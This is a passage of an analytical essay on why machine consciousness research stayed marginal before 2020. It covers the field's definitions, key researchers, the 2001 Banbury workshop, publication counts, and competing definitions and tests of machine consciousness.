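# Why machine consciousness research stayed marginal before 2020: weighing the explanations

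## What machine consciousness research was before 2020

Machine consciousness, or artificial consciousness, is research that models features of consciousness in computers or robots, or tries to make such systems conscious. From the 1990s to 2019, a small number of engineers, roboticists, philosophers and neuroscientists worked on it. They built robots that rehearsed movements before making them, wrote software based on psychological theories of attention, and argued about whether any of these systems could feel anything. The work stayed marginal, with few papers, posts, grants and venues, and it never became an established part of AI or neuroscience. Participants and observers disagree about why.

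### What the terms mean

Machine consciousness researchers had to distinguish two meanings of "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Functional consciousness is the information processing that goes with consciousness, such as attention, report and self-monitoring. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) traces this distinction to the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1995 separated experience from the availability of information for reasoning, reporting and deciding. An engineer can at least start writing a program for functional consciousness.

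The hard problem, named by the philosopher David Chalmers, is the question of why experience accompanies any physical or computational process at all. He contrasted it with "easy" problems, such as how a brain focuses attention or reports its own states, which a good enough explanation of the mechanism would solve.

Researchers took a further distinction from John Searle, who in 1980 had separated weak AI (the computer as a tool for studying minds) from strong AI (the programmed computer as a mind in its own right). In *Next-generation approaches to machine consciousness*, their overview for a 2005 symposium, Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance divided their own field the same way. Weak machine consciousness simulates the mechanisms or behaviour of consciousness, while strong machine consciousness tries to produce real experience. The distinction is not always clear because, as Elamrani points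 out, a machine that performed every function of human consciousness would be strong if functions are enough for experience, but weak if experience also needs something else, such as living tissue.

David Gamez, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, proposed a finer division that later sections will use. Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, sorted the research by what its authors were aiming at:

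- MC1 is conscious behaviour. People do a good deal without consciousness: Gamez cites a patient who, during an epileptic seizure, picked up a cup and drank from it while failing to answer to his name. MC1 covers what people seem to manage only when conscious, such as conversation. His example is the contestants for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test competition. The method is irrelevant here, and a huge lookup table would do.
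- MC2 is the cognitive characteristics of consciousness, among them imagination, emotion and a self. Tom Ziemke and colleagues, for example, simulated a small robot that kept moving much as before when they cut off its sensors, because it steered by its own predictions of what the sensors would have registered.
- MC3 is an architecture that some theory holds to be a cause or correlate of human consciousness. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues simulated a network of neurons in which a central workspace became active for difficult tasks and stayed out of easy ones.
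- MC4 is phenomenal consciousness itself. Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild, a simulated infant with a stomach, pain receptors and a network laid out after the brain's anatomy, was a search for the neural correlates of consciousness and perhaps an attempt to create experience.

A single system can fall into several classes. Gamez put IDA, a program that assigned US Navy sailors to new jobs, in the first three. He thought those three were relatively uncontroversial because work in them involves modelling things linked to consciousness, without any claim that the machine feels. A program can simulate fear without any fear being present, just as it can model the price of gold without containing gold.

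He also had to decide whose work counted as machine consciousness. He included Dehaene's simulations, although Dehaene's group did not present them that way. He left out the Darwin robots of Jeffrey Krichmar and Gerald Edelman, whose neural architecture is associated with consciousness, because Krichmar and Edelman had not explicitly linked the robots to it. Anyone who counts the field's papers or grants has to make similar choices, which affect the total.

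### The two ideas most often built

The psychologist Bernard Baars published global workspace theory in 1988. In this theory, the mind contains many specialised processes, such as perceiving, remembering and evaluating, that run unconsciously and in parallel. They compete, sometimes in coalitions, to place their contents in a shared workspace. The content most relevant to the present situation wins, and the workspace broadcasts it to all the other processes, which change their state in response before the next round begins. For Baars, the broadcast is the conscious event, and a succession of broadcasts makes up the stream of consciousness. The theory explains why people are conscious of little at a time while much else goes on unnoticed. It also gives consciousness the function of handling situations for which no single process has a routine ready.

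Global workspace theory appeals to programmers because a computer can carry out competition and broadcast. Stan Franklin gave IDA a workspace made of small software agents, and Dehaene and others built versions out of simulated neurons.

An internal model is a robot's representation of its own body and surroundings, which the robot can run forward to try out actions. In the basic loop that Chrisley and colleagues describe, the robot takes its current sensory input and predicts what input it would receive if it made a particular movement. It then treats the prediction as its current input, picks a second movement, and predicts again. By repeating this step, it can go through a whole course of action, with the sensations that would come with it, before moving. Chrisley had already written about doing this with a simple recurrent neural network in 1990. The early versions worked only with raw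 sensor and motor signals, which limited what a robot could "imagine". Later researchers added ways of predicting at a more abstract level.

Some researchers, including the Nokia engineer Pentti Haikonen, hold that being conscious consists in having an inner world. On this view, a robot that can represent things that have not happened, in the same format as its perceptions, looks like a candidate. Chrisley and colleagues admit that it is hard to say exactly why people consider imagination essential to consciousness. A rival camp, the enactivists, held that perceptual experience lies in a skilled, bodily engagement with the world and has relatively little to do with structures inside the head.

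The workspace and the internal model can be combined, as Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London did in a simulated robot. Its workspace rehearsed possible actions and gave less weight to those likely to end badly.

### From the first proposals to Banbury

In *How to Build a Conscious Machine* (1989), Leonard Angel wrote that any conscious system must have its own purposes, be able to attribute agency to others, and be able to learn much of a natural language from scratch and use it for its own ends and those of the people it talks to. He thought a machine that met these conditions would be minimally conscious, provided human consciousness obeys physical law. Gamez knew of no attempt to build one.

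Igor Aleksander, an electrical engineer at Imperial College, proposed a neural account of consciousness in 1992 and worked on it for more than two decades. His 1990s system, Magnus, relied on what he called "iconic learning", in which neurons exposed to sensory input take on a pattern of activity that can persist after the input has gone. He believed that an organism's mechanism for consciousness lay in the rich structure of such states. In Times Higher Education's *The ghost in the machine*, he dismissed some forty years of AI programs as "isolated and superficial simulations of behaviour".

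Consciousness science, the study of consciousness in humans and animals, was developing in the same decade, with its own conferences, a scholarly association and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. It was still new to many scientists. The Swartz Foundation's *Introduction* (2001) to a workshop it sponsored claimed that consciousness had been a subject for philosophers alone until a couple of years before. That is an overstatement, but it shows how the subject looked to a foundation that normally funded brain research.

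The workshop, titled "Can a machine be conscious?", was held on 13–16 May 2001 at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's Banbury Center on Long Island. The organisers were the neuroscientist Christof Koch, Chalmers, the engineer Rodney Goodman, the roboticist Owen Holland and the foundation's Jerry Swartz. In his editorial *Banbury Bound, or Can a machine be conscious?*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who attended, counted four philosophers, ten or eleven neuroscientists and psychologists, and six or seven computer scientists and engineers. Baars and Dehaene both spoke about the global workspace. The programme, the Swartz Foundation's *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2001), also lists a talk by Franklin on "conscious" software agents, whose title continues "We've got one running. How conscious is it? I don't know."

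At the end of the workshop, Koch asked for a show of hands. According to the *Editorial Introduction* (2003) to a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, every hand but one went up for "yes", to general astonishment. In his summary, the Swartz Foundation's *Final Report of the Workshop Can a Machine be Conscious* (2001), Koch stated the exact proposition, that no known fundamental law or principle forbids subjective feelings in artefacts that humans design or evolve. He described this as the only near-universal consensus of the meeting.

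The participants disagreed on nearly everything else. Some believed that nobody could build a conscious machine without first understanding biological consciousness, while others thought the global workspace was already a workable design. Many agreed that a conscious machine would need a sense of self and purpose and an ability to reason about itself, but others replied that none of these abilities would by themselves give rise to feelings. Dietrich recalls that each day ended with the same worry, because whatever process someone proposed as the basis of consciousness, the others could imagine a computer running it and feeling nothing. When Demetri Psaltis presented a game-playing program that focused its computation through an "awareness window", the philosopher Andy Clark asked whether the computer was therefore conscious, and Psaltis replied that it was not yet.

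So the famous vote committed its voters to rather little. They agreed that nothing known rules out machine consciousness, but not on when or how it might be achieved. Since nobody had asked the question on the first day, the vote cannot show that three days of argument changed any minds. It mattered more because it made the research seem legitimate. The 2003 editorial described it as the point at which machine consciousness went from philosophical diversion to real possibility, and Aleksander, in Robohub's *Machine consciousness* (2014), a short account for lay readers, likewise credited the workshop with helping to turn a speculation into a research programme. But Franklin's agent was already running in 2001, and Aleksander had been at work for years. The meeting brought together existing lines of research and encouraged others.

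### The 2000s and after

The next few years were busy. Gamez lists ten meetings between 2001 and 2008, in places including Skövde, Memphis, Turin, Lesvos and São Luís in Brazil. One symposium volume, AISB (2005), from the British society for AI and the simulation of behaviour, covers topics ranging from a probability scale for machine experience to the legal status of a conscious machine. Holland's group at Essex used a British research grant to build CRONOS, a robot with a humanlike skeleton. In 2007 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published another special issue on the subject. It included *Assessing Artificial Consciousness*, in which Aleksander, Awret and colleagues reviewed a new collection of papers edited by Antonio Chella and Riccardo Manzotti.

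The "in principle" claim reached a wider engineering public in June 2008, when Koch and Tononi (2008) wrote in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, published in *IEEE Spectrum*, that they saw no reason why a machine could not reproduce consciousness, at least in theory. That August, Nokia hosted a workshop on machine consciousness in Helsinki, where Aleksander gave the introductory speech, "Progress in Machine Consciousness: Back to Basics" (Nokia Research Center, *Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness 2008*, 2008).

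The people who recur in these programmes came from several disciplines:

| Researcher | Discipline and base | Main line of work |
|---|---|---|
| Igor Aleksander | Electrical engineering, Imperial College London | Neural networks that depict and recall a world |
| Bernard Baars | Psychology, Neurosciences Institute, San Diego | Global workspace theory |
| Stan Franklin | Computer and cognitive science, University of Memphis | IDA |
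| Stanislas Dehaene | Neuroscience, Orsay | Neural simulations of the workspace |
| Murray Shanahan | Computer science, Imperial College London | Workspace with internal rehearsal |
| Owen Holland | Robotics, University of Essex | CRONOS and internal models |
| Germund Hesslow and Tom Ziemke | Neurophysiology, Lund; cognitive science, Skövde | Consciousness as inner simulation |
| Pentti Haikonen | Engineering, Nokia, Helsinki | Neural architecture with inner speech and emotion |
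| Antonio Chella | Robotics, University of Palermo | Museum-guide robot that checks expected against actual images |
| Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley | Philosophy and AI, Birmingham and Sussex | Mental states as several interacting virtual machines |

In 2009 the field got its own journal, the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, which ran until 2014. Interest continued after it closed. In the summer of 2017 SRI International, a Californian research institute, held eight workshops on technology and consciousness. *Technology and Consciousness* (Rushby and Sanchez, 2018) describes their overall goal as assessing whether machine consciousness is possible, which is close to the question asked at Banbury sixteen years earlier. The journal resumed in 2020 as the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*.

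### Two motives

Researchers had two reasons for this work, and most statements of the field's purpose mention both. In *Designing Conscious Systems*, Aleksander (2009) wrote that the first aim was to clarify what it is for any organism to be conscious, and the second was to find out whether machines could be conscious and what use this might be. Elamrani likewise finds that throughout the field's history, researchers studied artificial consciousness both to understand natural consciousness and to improve AI.

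The motives require different evidence. If the aim is to understand natural consciousness, a model succeeds when it explains or predicts something about people or animals, even if it never controls a robot. Dehaene's group worked to this standard. They derived predictions about brain imaging from their simulations, and compared a simulation with human subjects on the attentional blink, the brief lapse in which people miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession.

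If the aim is to build a better machine, performance matters and resemblance to the brain is optional. In the Robohub article, Aleksander argued that consciousness would make machines more autonomous. A robot without it needs an expert to build in its driving skills, whereas a conscious robot could take lessons. But rival researchers with no interest in consciousness may get the same performance by other means, and Aleksander conceded that a conscious machine's advantage over a non-conscious one that behaves identically is not always evident. Many in the field settled for an intermediate test, which Chrisley and colleagues call the "engineering" approach. A system passes if it does the kinds of things that require consciousness when a human does them, even if philosophers still have doubts.

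Neither standard can test for strong machine consciousness. Even if a model fit every measurement and a robot outperformed every competitor, we still wouldn't know whether either of them feels anything. Anyone who claims the field failed therefore has to specify which aim it failed to achieve.

### Six explanations

Participants and observers have blamed the field's marginal position on the following:

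1. Researchers never agreed on a definition of consciousness or on a test for it, so nobody could tell whether a project had succeeded.
2. The hard problem put the most ambitious goal, real experience, beyond explanation and verification, which kept other scientists away.
3. The machines did too little that ordinary programs and robots could not do as well.
4. Money was scarce and grants were short, so groups could not build on what they had made.
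5. The researchers were few, and they worked in too many countries, disciplines and journals to form a lasting community.
6. Inflated claims and excited press coverage cost the field its standing with the scientists it needed to persuade.

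## How marginal the field was, and how to test an explanation of it

A field can be marginal in at least four ways. It may publish little, have little money and few posts, lack its own journals and meetings, or have little respect from researchers in neighbouring fields, which for machine consciousness were AI and neuroscience. These do not always occur together, and an explanation that fits one may not fit another. A shortage of grants could explain why a group stopped building robots, but would hardly explain why an AI researcher who had read the group's papers thought the subject unimportant.

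### Output

Elamrani searched Google Scholar for "artificial consciousness" or "machine consciousness" and got 166 results for 1950–2009, 343 for 2010–2019 and 480 since 2020. The yearly averages are:

| Period | Results | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–2009 | 166 | 2.8 |
| 2010–2019 | 343 | 34 |
| 2020–2025 | 480 | 80 to 96, depending on how much of 2025 the search covered |

The twelvefold jump between the first two rows is misleading, because hardly anyone worked on the subject for most of the sixty years in the first row. If all 166 results came from 1990–2009, the average was about 8 a year. If they all came from 2000–2009, it was about 17, and even in that case output in the 2010s was twice as high.

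Elamrani does not specify whether the search covered titles or full texts, but the totals suggest titles. A full-text search would pick up every article in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* and every paper that cites one, so 343 results in ten years would be surprisingly few. If so, the search missed most of the field.

The journal's last volume, from 2014, shows how much a title search misses. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists 17 items in it, of which two have "machine consciousness" in the title and none has "artificial consciousness". The other fifteen include a paper by Michael Graziano and Taylor Webb on the attention schema theory, which holds that consciousness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Elamrani now treats that theory and the global workspace as central to current work on artificial consciousness. Of ten articles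 that Ingenta Connect lists from the 2003 special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, only Holland and Goodman's paper on robots with internal models has either phrase in its title. The search would miss Cotterill's CyberChild paper and Franklin's "A Conscious Artifact?". It would also miss the papers by Aleksander, Haikonen and the neuroscientist Anil Seth in the first issue of another new journal, listed in dblp's *Cognitive Computation, Volume 1* (2009).

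Other errors inflate the count. A book review or a philosopher's argument that machine consciousness is impossible counts the same as a working robot. Some of the growth may also come from a change of vocabulary. Gamez observed in 2008 that "machine consciousness" was gradually becoming the standard name, in competition with "artificial consciousness" and "digital sentience". As more people adopted the name, a search for it would return more papers even if the amount of research stayed the same.

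AI was growing too. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021), a study of how many papers AI authors write, covers 9,734 AI publications from 2008 to 2017. That is about 970 a year, against 34 for machine consciousness in the 2010s. The two searches differ too much for the ratio to mean a great deal, but the trend is useful. Annual AI output in the sample roughly quadrupled, from 527 publications in 2008 to 2,085 in 2017. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which covers 13 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024, also shows steady growth in all five subfields it compares. Machine consciousness could therefore double its output and still shrink as a share of AI.

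### Money, posts and venues

Publication counts tell us little about funding and jobs, since researchers can publish on machine consciousness while employed to do something else. Aleksander's post was in electrical engineering and Gamez's in computer science. A department that loses its professor of electrical engineering will look for another, but it has no reason to seek one who also works on machine consciousness. Grants like the one behind CRONOS could pay for assistants and equipment, but only for a few years.

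At first, the field relied on other fields' journals and conferences. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published special issues on machine consciousness, AISB held a symposium in 2005, and the main American AI society held another in 2007, with papers on robot self-consciousness, a simulated workspace and whether machines must be zombies (AAAI, 2007). The field's own journal was supposed to end this dependence. Its announcement on a specialist website promised "unity and visibility" for research then scattered over many unrelated journals (Conscious Robots, *International Journal of Machine Consciousness (IJMC)*, 2008).

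The journal published less machine consciousness research than its six-year run suggests. Its June 2012 issue was a special issue on mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer, which is a different project (World Scientific, *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, 2012). The June 2014 issue consisted almost entirely of reviews of two books, one by Haikonen and one by Aleksander and Helen Morton, with replies from the authors. The journal stopped after publishing five more articles that December. The field's output that decade was still at least double that of the decade before, so the journal's end doesn't show that the field collapsed in 2014.

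### Standing in AI and neuroscience

In *Artificial intelligence and consciousness* (2007), a handbook chapter, the computer scientist Drew McDermott judged consciousness "only marginally relevant" to AI, because most AI researchers had more pressing problems. He thought AI had contributed little to the study of consciousness because almost everyone in the field preferred better-defined, less controversial problems. *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* (2020) reported that machine learning researchers still largely ignored the subject, partly because some doubted that a computer could ever simulate a brain or consciousness, and because the problem looked extremely hard and the results so far were meagre.

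Still, AI's institutions made room for the field. Besides the 2007 symposium, Conscious Robots records a tutorial on AI and machine consciousness that Chella gave at AAAI's main conference in Atlanta in July 2010. Yet most AI researchers went on working on other things, which is harder to explain than a ban would be.

In neuroscience, the question of whether machines could be conscious had a better reputation than the field that studied it. Koch and Dehaene both took the possibility seriously. In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017), Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued that current machines mostly do the kind of processing that the human brain does unconsciously, and that the conscious kinds might inspire new designs. But Gamez had found generally little overlap between experimental work on the brain and the machine models based on it. He judged that Dehaene's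 group cared about architectures (MC3) and had little interest in the other three classes.

### The case that the field was rising

People in the field often described it as growing. Gamez wrote of a "growing number of meetings", and the computer scientist James Reggia titled his 2013 survey in *Neural Networks* *The rise of machine consciousness*.

They were right about output, but the meetings are weaker evidence. Gamez's list of ten has two meetings in 2001, two in 2003 and one in each of the other years to 2008, so six fall in the first four years and four in the last four. He compiled the list in 2007, so it leaves out Nokia's Helsinki workshop of August 2008, but including it raises the later total only to five. There were one or two meetings a year, with no sign that they were becoming more frequent.

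A field can double its output, from 17 papers a year to 34, and still be marginal. Someone who remembers when there were no meetings will notice the growth, while an AI researcher with thousands of other papers to read may never come across the field. An explanation therefore has to show why machine consciousness stayed small and poorly regarded for two decades even though it survived and its output rose.

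### Four tests

According to each of the six explanations, a condition such as a missing definition or a lack of money kept the field marginal. Four tests help decide whether it did.

The most basic test is *presence*, which requires that the condition an explanation cites existed in the part of the field it supposedly held back. If an obstacle affects only attempts to create real experience, and most projects modelled attention or imagination, then it did not affect most of the field. Outsiders may have judged the whole field by its most ambitious part, but that is a different explanation and needs its own evidence.

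*Timing* matters for any condition that changed. The change should come before the shift in the field's activity that it is supposed to explain, and should push activity in the right direction. The shifts to explain are the series of meetings and projects after 2001, the journal's publication from 2009 to 2014, the higher output of the 2010s and the faster growth after 2020. A condition that never changed, as the hard problem arguably did not, may explain why the field was always small, but it cannot by itself explain why the field did better in one decade than another.

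*Comparison* means checking whether other fields prospered under the same condition. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, Manzotti and Chella (2018), two of the field's leading figures, defended research on robot consciousness against the complaint that nobody can define consciousness. They cited one review that found 21 proposed tests for consciousness in machines, and another that found more than 70 definitions of intelligence. The disagreement about intelligence did not stop AI, so the lack of an agreed definition cannot be enough on its own to keep a field marginal. It could still do harm in combination with a problem AI never faced, so a counterexample from another field weakens an explanation but doesn't always rule it out.

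The last test is whether there is documentation of how the condition led to the outcome. Good evidence would be a report in which a referee rejects a proposal because of that condition, or a researcher's account of why they left. McDermott's remark describes one possible way this could happen, in which AI researchers see a badly defined and controversial problem and choose another. He was well placed to know his colleagues' tastes, but a survey of them, or testimony from someone who considered the subject and decided against it, would be stronger evidence.

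An explanation that fails the presence test is ruled out, while the other tests can be passed to varying degrees. Documenting how a condition had its effect in one case shows only that the condition mattered at least once.

### Causes that may be effects

Most of the suspected causes are also what one would expect in any marginal field, whatever had made it marginal. Funding is the clearest example. A lack of grants could have kept groups small, so that they built unimpressive machines and other scientists ignored them. Equally, other scientists could have been unimpressed first and then refused the grants when they sat on funding panels. Both sequences end in a small, poorly funded field with a low reputation, so that outcome alone cannot show whether the lack of money or the low reputation came first.

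The order of events can sometimes show whether a lack of money was a cause or an effect. If a group's results are well received but its grant runs out for unrelated reasons and the work stops, the lack of money is a cause. If the funder refuses to renew because reviewers found the results weak, the lack of money is mostly an effect, although it will then prevent the group from producing better results. A shared cause is also possible, since a topic that seems disreputable may put off funders and journal editors independently.

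Rushby and Sanchez illustrate the difficulty. They note that the field seemed to have no central forum, since its journal had closed in 2014, and add that "perhaps as a result" recent work was revisiting old questions. Their evidence is the 2017 paper by Dehaene and colleagues and a reply by Olivia Carter and colleagues, who objected that the important question was whether machines have subjective experiences. But the repetition could just as plausibly have contributed to the journal's closure, because a field that keeps returning to the same questions gives a journal little new to print. The timing also fits their suggestion poorly. They cite a 2009 paper as evidence that the questions were old, but the journal opened that year, and the questions were still unsettled after the field had had a forum for nearly six years.

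### Who is giving the explanation

Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Insiders know things others don't, such as which applications failed and why a robot never worked properly, but they also have reason to blame circumstances rather than the work, and to make the field look healthier than it was. Manzotti and Chella write that neuroscientists take seriously the possibility of conscious robots in the near future, but they support this with Koch's statement from the Banbury workshop, which concerned only what is possible in principle. Similarly, the people who announced the journal had reason to describe the research as scattered, because they were launching the journal to unify it. There is also a selection effect, because the reviews and editorials come from people who stayed in the field and not from, say, doctoral students who considered it and chose computer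 vision.

Outsiders have less to defend than people in the field, but they often know less about it. Rushby and Sanchez wrote their report a year after the workshops it describes, and were mainly concerned with whether a machine might become conscious by accident. They spent only about three pages on deliberate attempts to build a conscious machine. Outsiders notice the most visible events, such as a journal closing, and can easily mistake them for the explanation. They also tend to say what large groups of people think without having asked them, as McDermott did for "almost everyone" in AI.

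Both kinds of witness are most reliable on what they saw for themselves, and insiders are especially credible when they say something against their own interest. The journal devoted its third issue, in June 2010, to Aaron Sloman's paper "An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness". According to the summary in Conscious Robots' *Third Issue of the IJMC*, a good theory would have to explain how minds arrive at such different views of consciousness, and no design so far came close. Gamez, in a review meant to show the field's progress, wrote that machine consciousness was not a unified field and had no clearly defined goals. He had good reason to present the field as unified, so his admission carries more weight than the same complaint from an outsider.

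## No agreed definition and no test of success

According to this explanation, researchers never settled on a common target, so nobody could say that one system was better than another, and results did not build on each other. The disagreement is easy to show, but it is less clear whether it held researchers back. People who define consciousness differently can still borrow each other's methods, and a definition that everyone accepts does little good if nobody can tell which machines meet it.

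### Rival definitions, applied to one robot

In 2003 Igor Aleksander and Barry Dunmall published five axioms naming the mechanisms they thought were the minimum needed for consciousness. They hoped the axioms would help settle which organisms are conscious, though Aleksander regarded the list as a first version, open to revision.

The simulated robot that Tom Ziemke and colleagues blindfolded makes a convenient test case because it is so simple. As Gamez describes it, its neural network had two modules. One turned sensory input into movement, and an evolutionary algorithm had tuned it to avoid obstacles and move fast in straight lines. The other predicted the sensory input of the next moment, and its predictions replaced the real input once the sensors were off. The five axioms apply to it roughly as follows:

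| Axiom | What it requires | Ziemke's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Depiction | Perceptual states that represent parts of the world and where they are | Doubtful: it reacts to obstacles, but may not represent where they are |
| Imagination | Recalling parts of the world, or creating sensations like them | Yes, when it runs on its own predictions |
| Attention | Selecting which parts of the world to depict or imagine | No |
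| Planning | Controlling sequences of states in order to plan actions | No: it predicts step after step but compares no alternatives |
| Emotion | Affective states that evaluate planned actions and determine what to do | No |

Aleksander and Dunmall held all five to be necessary, so by their list the robot is not conscious.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, presented a longer list at SRI's 2017 workshops. He was after "cognitive consciousness", meaning states such as believing, knowing and intending, considered without any reference to feeling. Rushby and Sanchez list his eleven axioms, which describe an agent with human-level cognition:

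1. It plans (Bringsjord took this one from Aleksander and Dunmall).
2. It believes what it perceives.
3. It believes what it knows.
4. If it knows something, it knows that it knows it.
5. It identifies as having a property because it believes it has it.
6. It has a unique sense of self.
7. It can have emotions that are not just combinations of basic ones.
8. Its conscious processing is irreversible.
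9. It perceives or believes that it is free.
10. It understands causation.
11. It has beliefs about itself.

The eleven axioms have no counterpart to imagination or attention, two of Aleksander's five, and his list has no sense of self or belief in freedom. The eleven are also awkward to apply to Ziemke's robot. A robot that knows nothing trivially satisfies the third and fourth axioms, since there is nothing it knows but doesn't believe, yet it fails the axioms that require beliefs about itself.

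Bringsjord also developed a measure, Λ, that gives a clearer verdict. *Introducing Λ for Measuring Cognitive Consciousness*, which he wrote with Govindarajulu, scores an agent by the logical complexity of what it believes, knows, intends and so on. An agent that knows only that another agent knows the formal definition of a limit in calculus scores 3 on one component, because the definition has three layers of "for every" and "there is". Insects score zero, and so do machines that are purely statistical or neural networks, which would include Ziemke's robot. Fictional characters can score high. Poe's detective Dupin does, because he works out what a criminal believes about the beliefs of the police.

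The Hungarian computer scientist Norbert Bátfai wanted a simpler definition, with conditions that people can easily check. In *Conscious Machines and Consciousness Oriented Programming* (2011), he complained that similar models typically involved a detailed description of a sophisticated architecture. He proposed that a program is conscious if it can predict its future input better than a random guess. It is self-conscious if it can predict its own future state that well, and "intuitive" if it is conscious and acts on its predicted input instead of the real one. By these definitions, if the predictions of Ziemke's robot beat chance, it is conscious, and when blindfolded it is also intuitive.

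Bátfai's condition is very broad. His own examples of conscious programs include a stock market chart that forecasts prices and a text editor that guesses the user's next words, as mobile phones already did. He pointed out that a programmer can make a program conscious "trivially" by delaying all its input and also giving it access to the undelayed input. In his more formal version, he records a 1 each time the program predicts its input correctly and a 0 each time it fails, and counts the behaviour as conscious if the resulting sequence is not random, meaning that a shorter description could generate it. A program that gets every prediction wrong would pass, because a short description can generate an unbroken row of zeros. Bátfai also noted that no algorithm can decide, in general, whether a sequence is random in this sense, so the formal version is not easy to check.

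Even within Imperial College, agreement on Aleksander's five axioms did not settle which machines qualified. Shanahan built his global workspace robot with Aleksander's own neural simulator. According to Gamez, he claimed that it respected all five axioms but was cautious about attributing experience to it. In 2006 Aleksander and Helen Morton added the requirement that any machine that might have experiences must contain machinery representing how the world, and the machine within it, seem from the machine's own point of view. They argued that Aleksander's architecture meets this requirement and the global workspace does not. Shanahan's robot therefore apparently satisfies the five axioms but not the 2006 requirement.

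Aleksander's criterion favoured his own architecture, and Bringsjord's measure gives zero to neural networks but can give higher scores to the logic-based agents his own laboratory builds. Neither man necessarily rigged his test, since people naturally build what they think matters. But a rival whose machine scored zero had little reason to accept the result.

### Scales and tests

Some researchers tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. At Nokia's 2008 workshop, Arrabales Moreno, Ledezma Espino and Sanchis de Miguel argued in *ConsScale* (2008) that consciousness comes in degrees, and proposed a linear scale for classifying artificial agents. They admitted that how to test for consciousness was still an open question even in living organisms. A fuller account, *ConsScale* (2010), describes accurately assessing a machine's potential level of consciousness as one of the field's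 key problems.

Each level of ConsScale has criteria for both an agent's architecture and its behaviour. The scale starts at level −1, "Disembodied", which Conscious Robots describes as covering systems that have no defined boundaries and are easily confused with their surroundings. The biological analogy is an amino acid in a protein. "Empathic" agents are at level 8 and "social" ones at level 9. The scale's designers thought it sensible to build empathic agents first so that they could then develop social ones, taking the evolution of consciousness in nature as a guide. In answers on Conscious Robots, they conceded that whether this was the best route was an open question.

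A scale of ordered levels suits machines that acquire their abilities in the expected order. Ziemke's robot has a rudimentary imagination but no attention or emotion, so its level would depend on how strictly a rater treated the missing abilities. Conscious Robots describes the scale as a rating of cognitive development, based on how well an agent integrates its skills, so people could at least use it without agreeing on whether any machine feels anything. In a later paper, the group offered it as a tool for cognitive architectures in general. In *Assessing and Characterizing the Cognitive Power of Machine Consciousness Implementations*, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis added a graphical profile of each agent's powers to help with analysis and comparison. In *Strategies for Measuring Machine Consciousness*, they compared several measures and set out requirements that a suitable one should meet.

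Gamez had devised a different scale in 2005. It ranks machine architectures and implementations by how likely they are to be capable of experience, but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Gamez was responding to philosophers who argued that nobody could isolate the factors that experience depends on. Because ConsScale ranks machines by cognitive skill, the two scales could put the same two robots in opposite orders without either being wrong.

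It is unclear whether any other group rated its own machine on either scale. The published accounts of ConsScale cited here all come from its designers in Madrid. But researchers outside Aleksander's group did use his axioms. Shanahan measured his own robot against them, and Bringsjord borrowed one.

The number of tests also grew. Manzotti and Chella cited 21 in the field's defence, which matches the count in a 2015 survey by Raoult and Yampolskiy that Rushby and Sanchez also used. In a 2019 review, Elamrani and Yampolskiy sorted the previous decade's tests into those that examine a machine's architecture and those that examine its behaviour. Architectural tests could apparently detect experience, but they require a theory of which architectures produce it, and the theories conflict.

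Rushby and Sanchez found most of the 21 tests either too hard or too easy. Many assume that the subject can hold a conversation, which would rule out infants and animals. A machine can easily be programmed to pass the mirror test, in which a subject has to recognise its own reflection. Rushby and Sanchez concluded that there were no good tests for phenomenal consciousness.

Only four of the 21 give a number. One is Φ, from Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. Φ compares the information in a whole system with the total in its parts once they are disconnected. It could not have ranked this field's programs, because Tononi and Koch hold that conventional computation does not produce consciousness, whatever program is running. People who discussed Φ at length also disagreed about it. At the SRI workshops, both discussion groups in the neuroscience session thought it a promising or reasonable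 measure, while a group in the computation session judged it inadequate for phenomenal consciousness. Bringsjord devised Λ that summer, after arguing with Tononi and Koch about Φ. He gives insects a Λ of zero and contrasts this with their view that even lower animals are conscious.

### Critics who blamed the concepts

Emanuel Diamant, an Israeli researcher who had worked on image analysis, wrote in *Not only a lack of right definitions* (2010) that attempts to build machines with human-like capabilities had made unsatisfactory progress "despite widespread sympathy and abundant funding". He blamed blurred notions of cognition and intelligence, which he traced to a failure to define data, information and knowledge. He cited a collection of 130 definitions of these three terms from 45 scholars, and the survey of more than 70 definitions of intelligence. Manzotti and Chella later used that survey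 to show that a field can do without an agreed definition.

Diamant's complaint covers much more than machine consciousness. The funding he calls abundant came from the European Commission and DARPA, the American military research agency, under labels that included "Cognitive Robotics" and "Machine Learning" as well as "Machine Consciousness". His complaint therefore gives little indication of how much money reached machine consciousness groups.

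His remedy was to define the basic terms in order. Data are elementary facts, and information is a description of the structures in them. Information can be physical, such as a description of the regions of an image, or semantic, in the form of a story in natural language. Knowledge is semantic information held in memory, and intelligence is a system's ability to process information. He says the last definition fits bacteria and plants as well as people and robots. The field needed a way to decide which of two robots was better, and a definition that broad would not provide one.

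Aaron Sloman instead proposed, in a 2010 paper, dropping "consciousness" as a target and studying the many things that different kinds of minds can do, and how they do them. Researchers could then try to explain why definitions of consciousness conflict, without having to resolve the conflict before starting work. His advice was practical, because an engineer can specify what a robot should perceive, remember or plan without using the word. But a field that followed it would have had little reason to call itself machine consciousness, and it is hard to see what would have separated it from the rest of AI.

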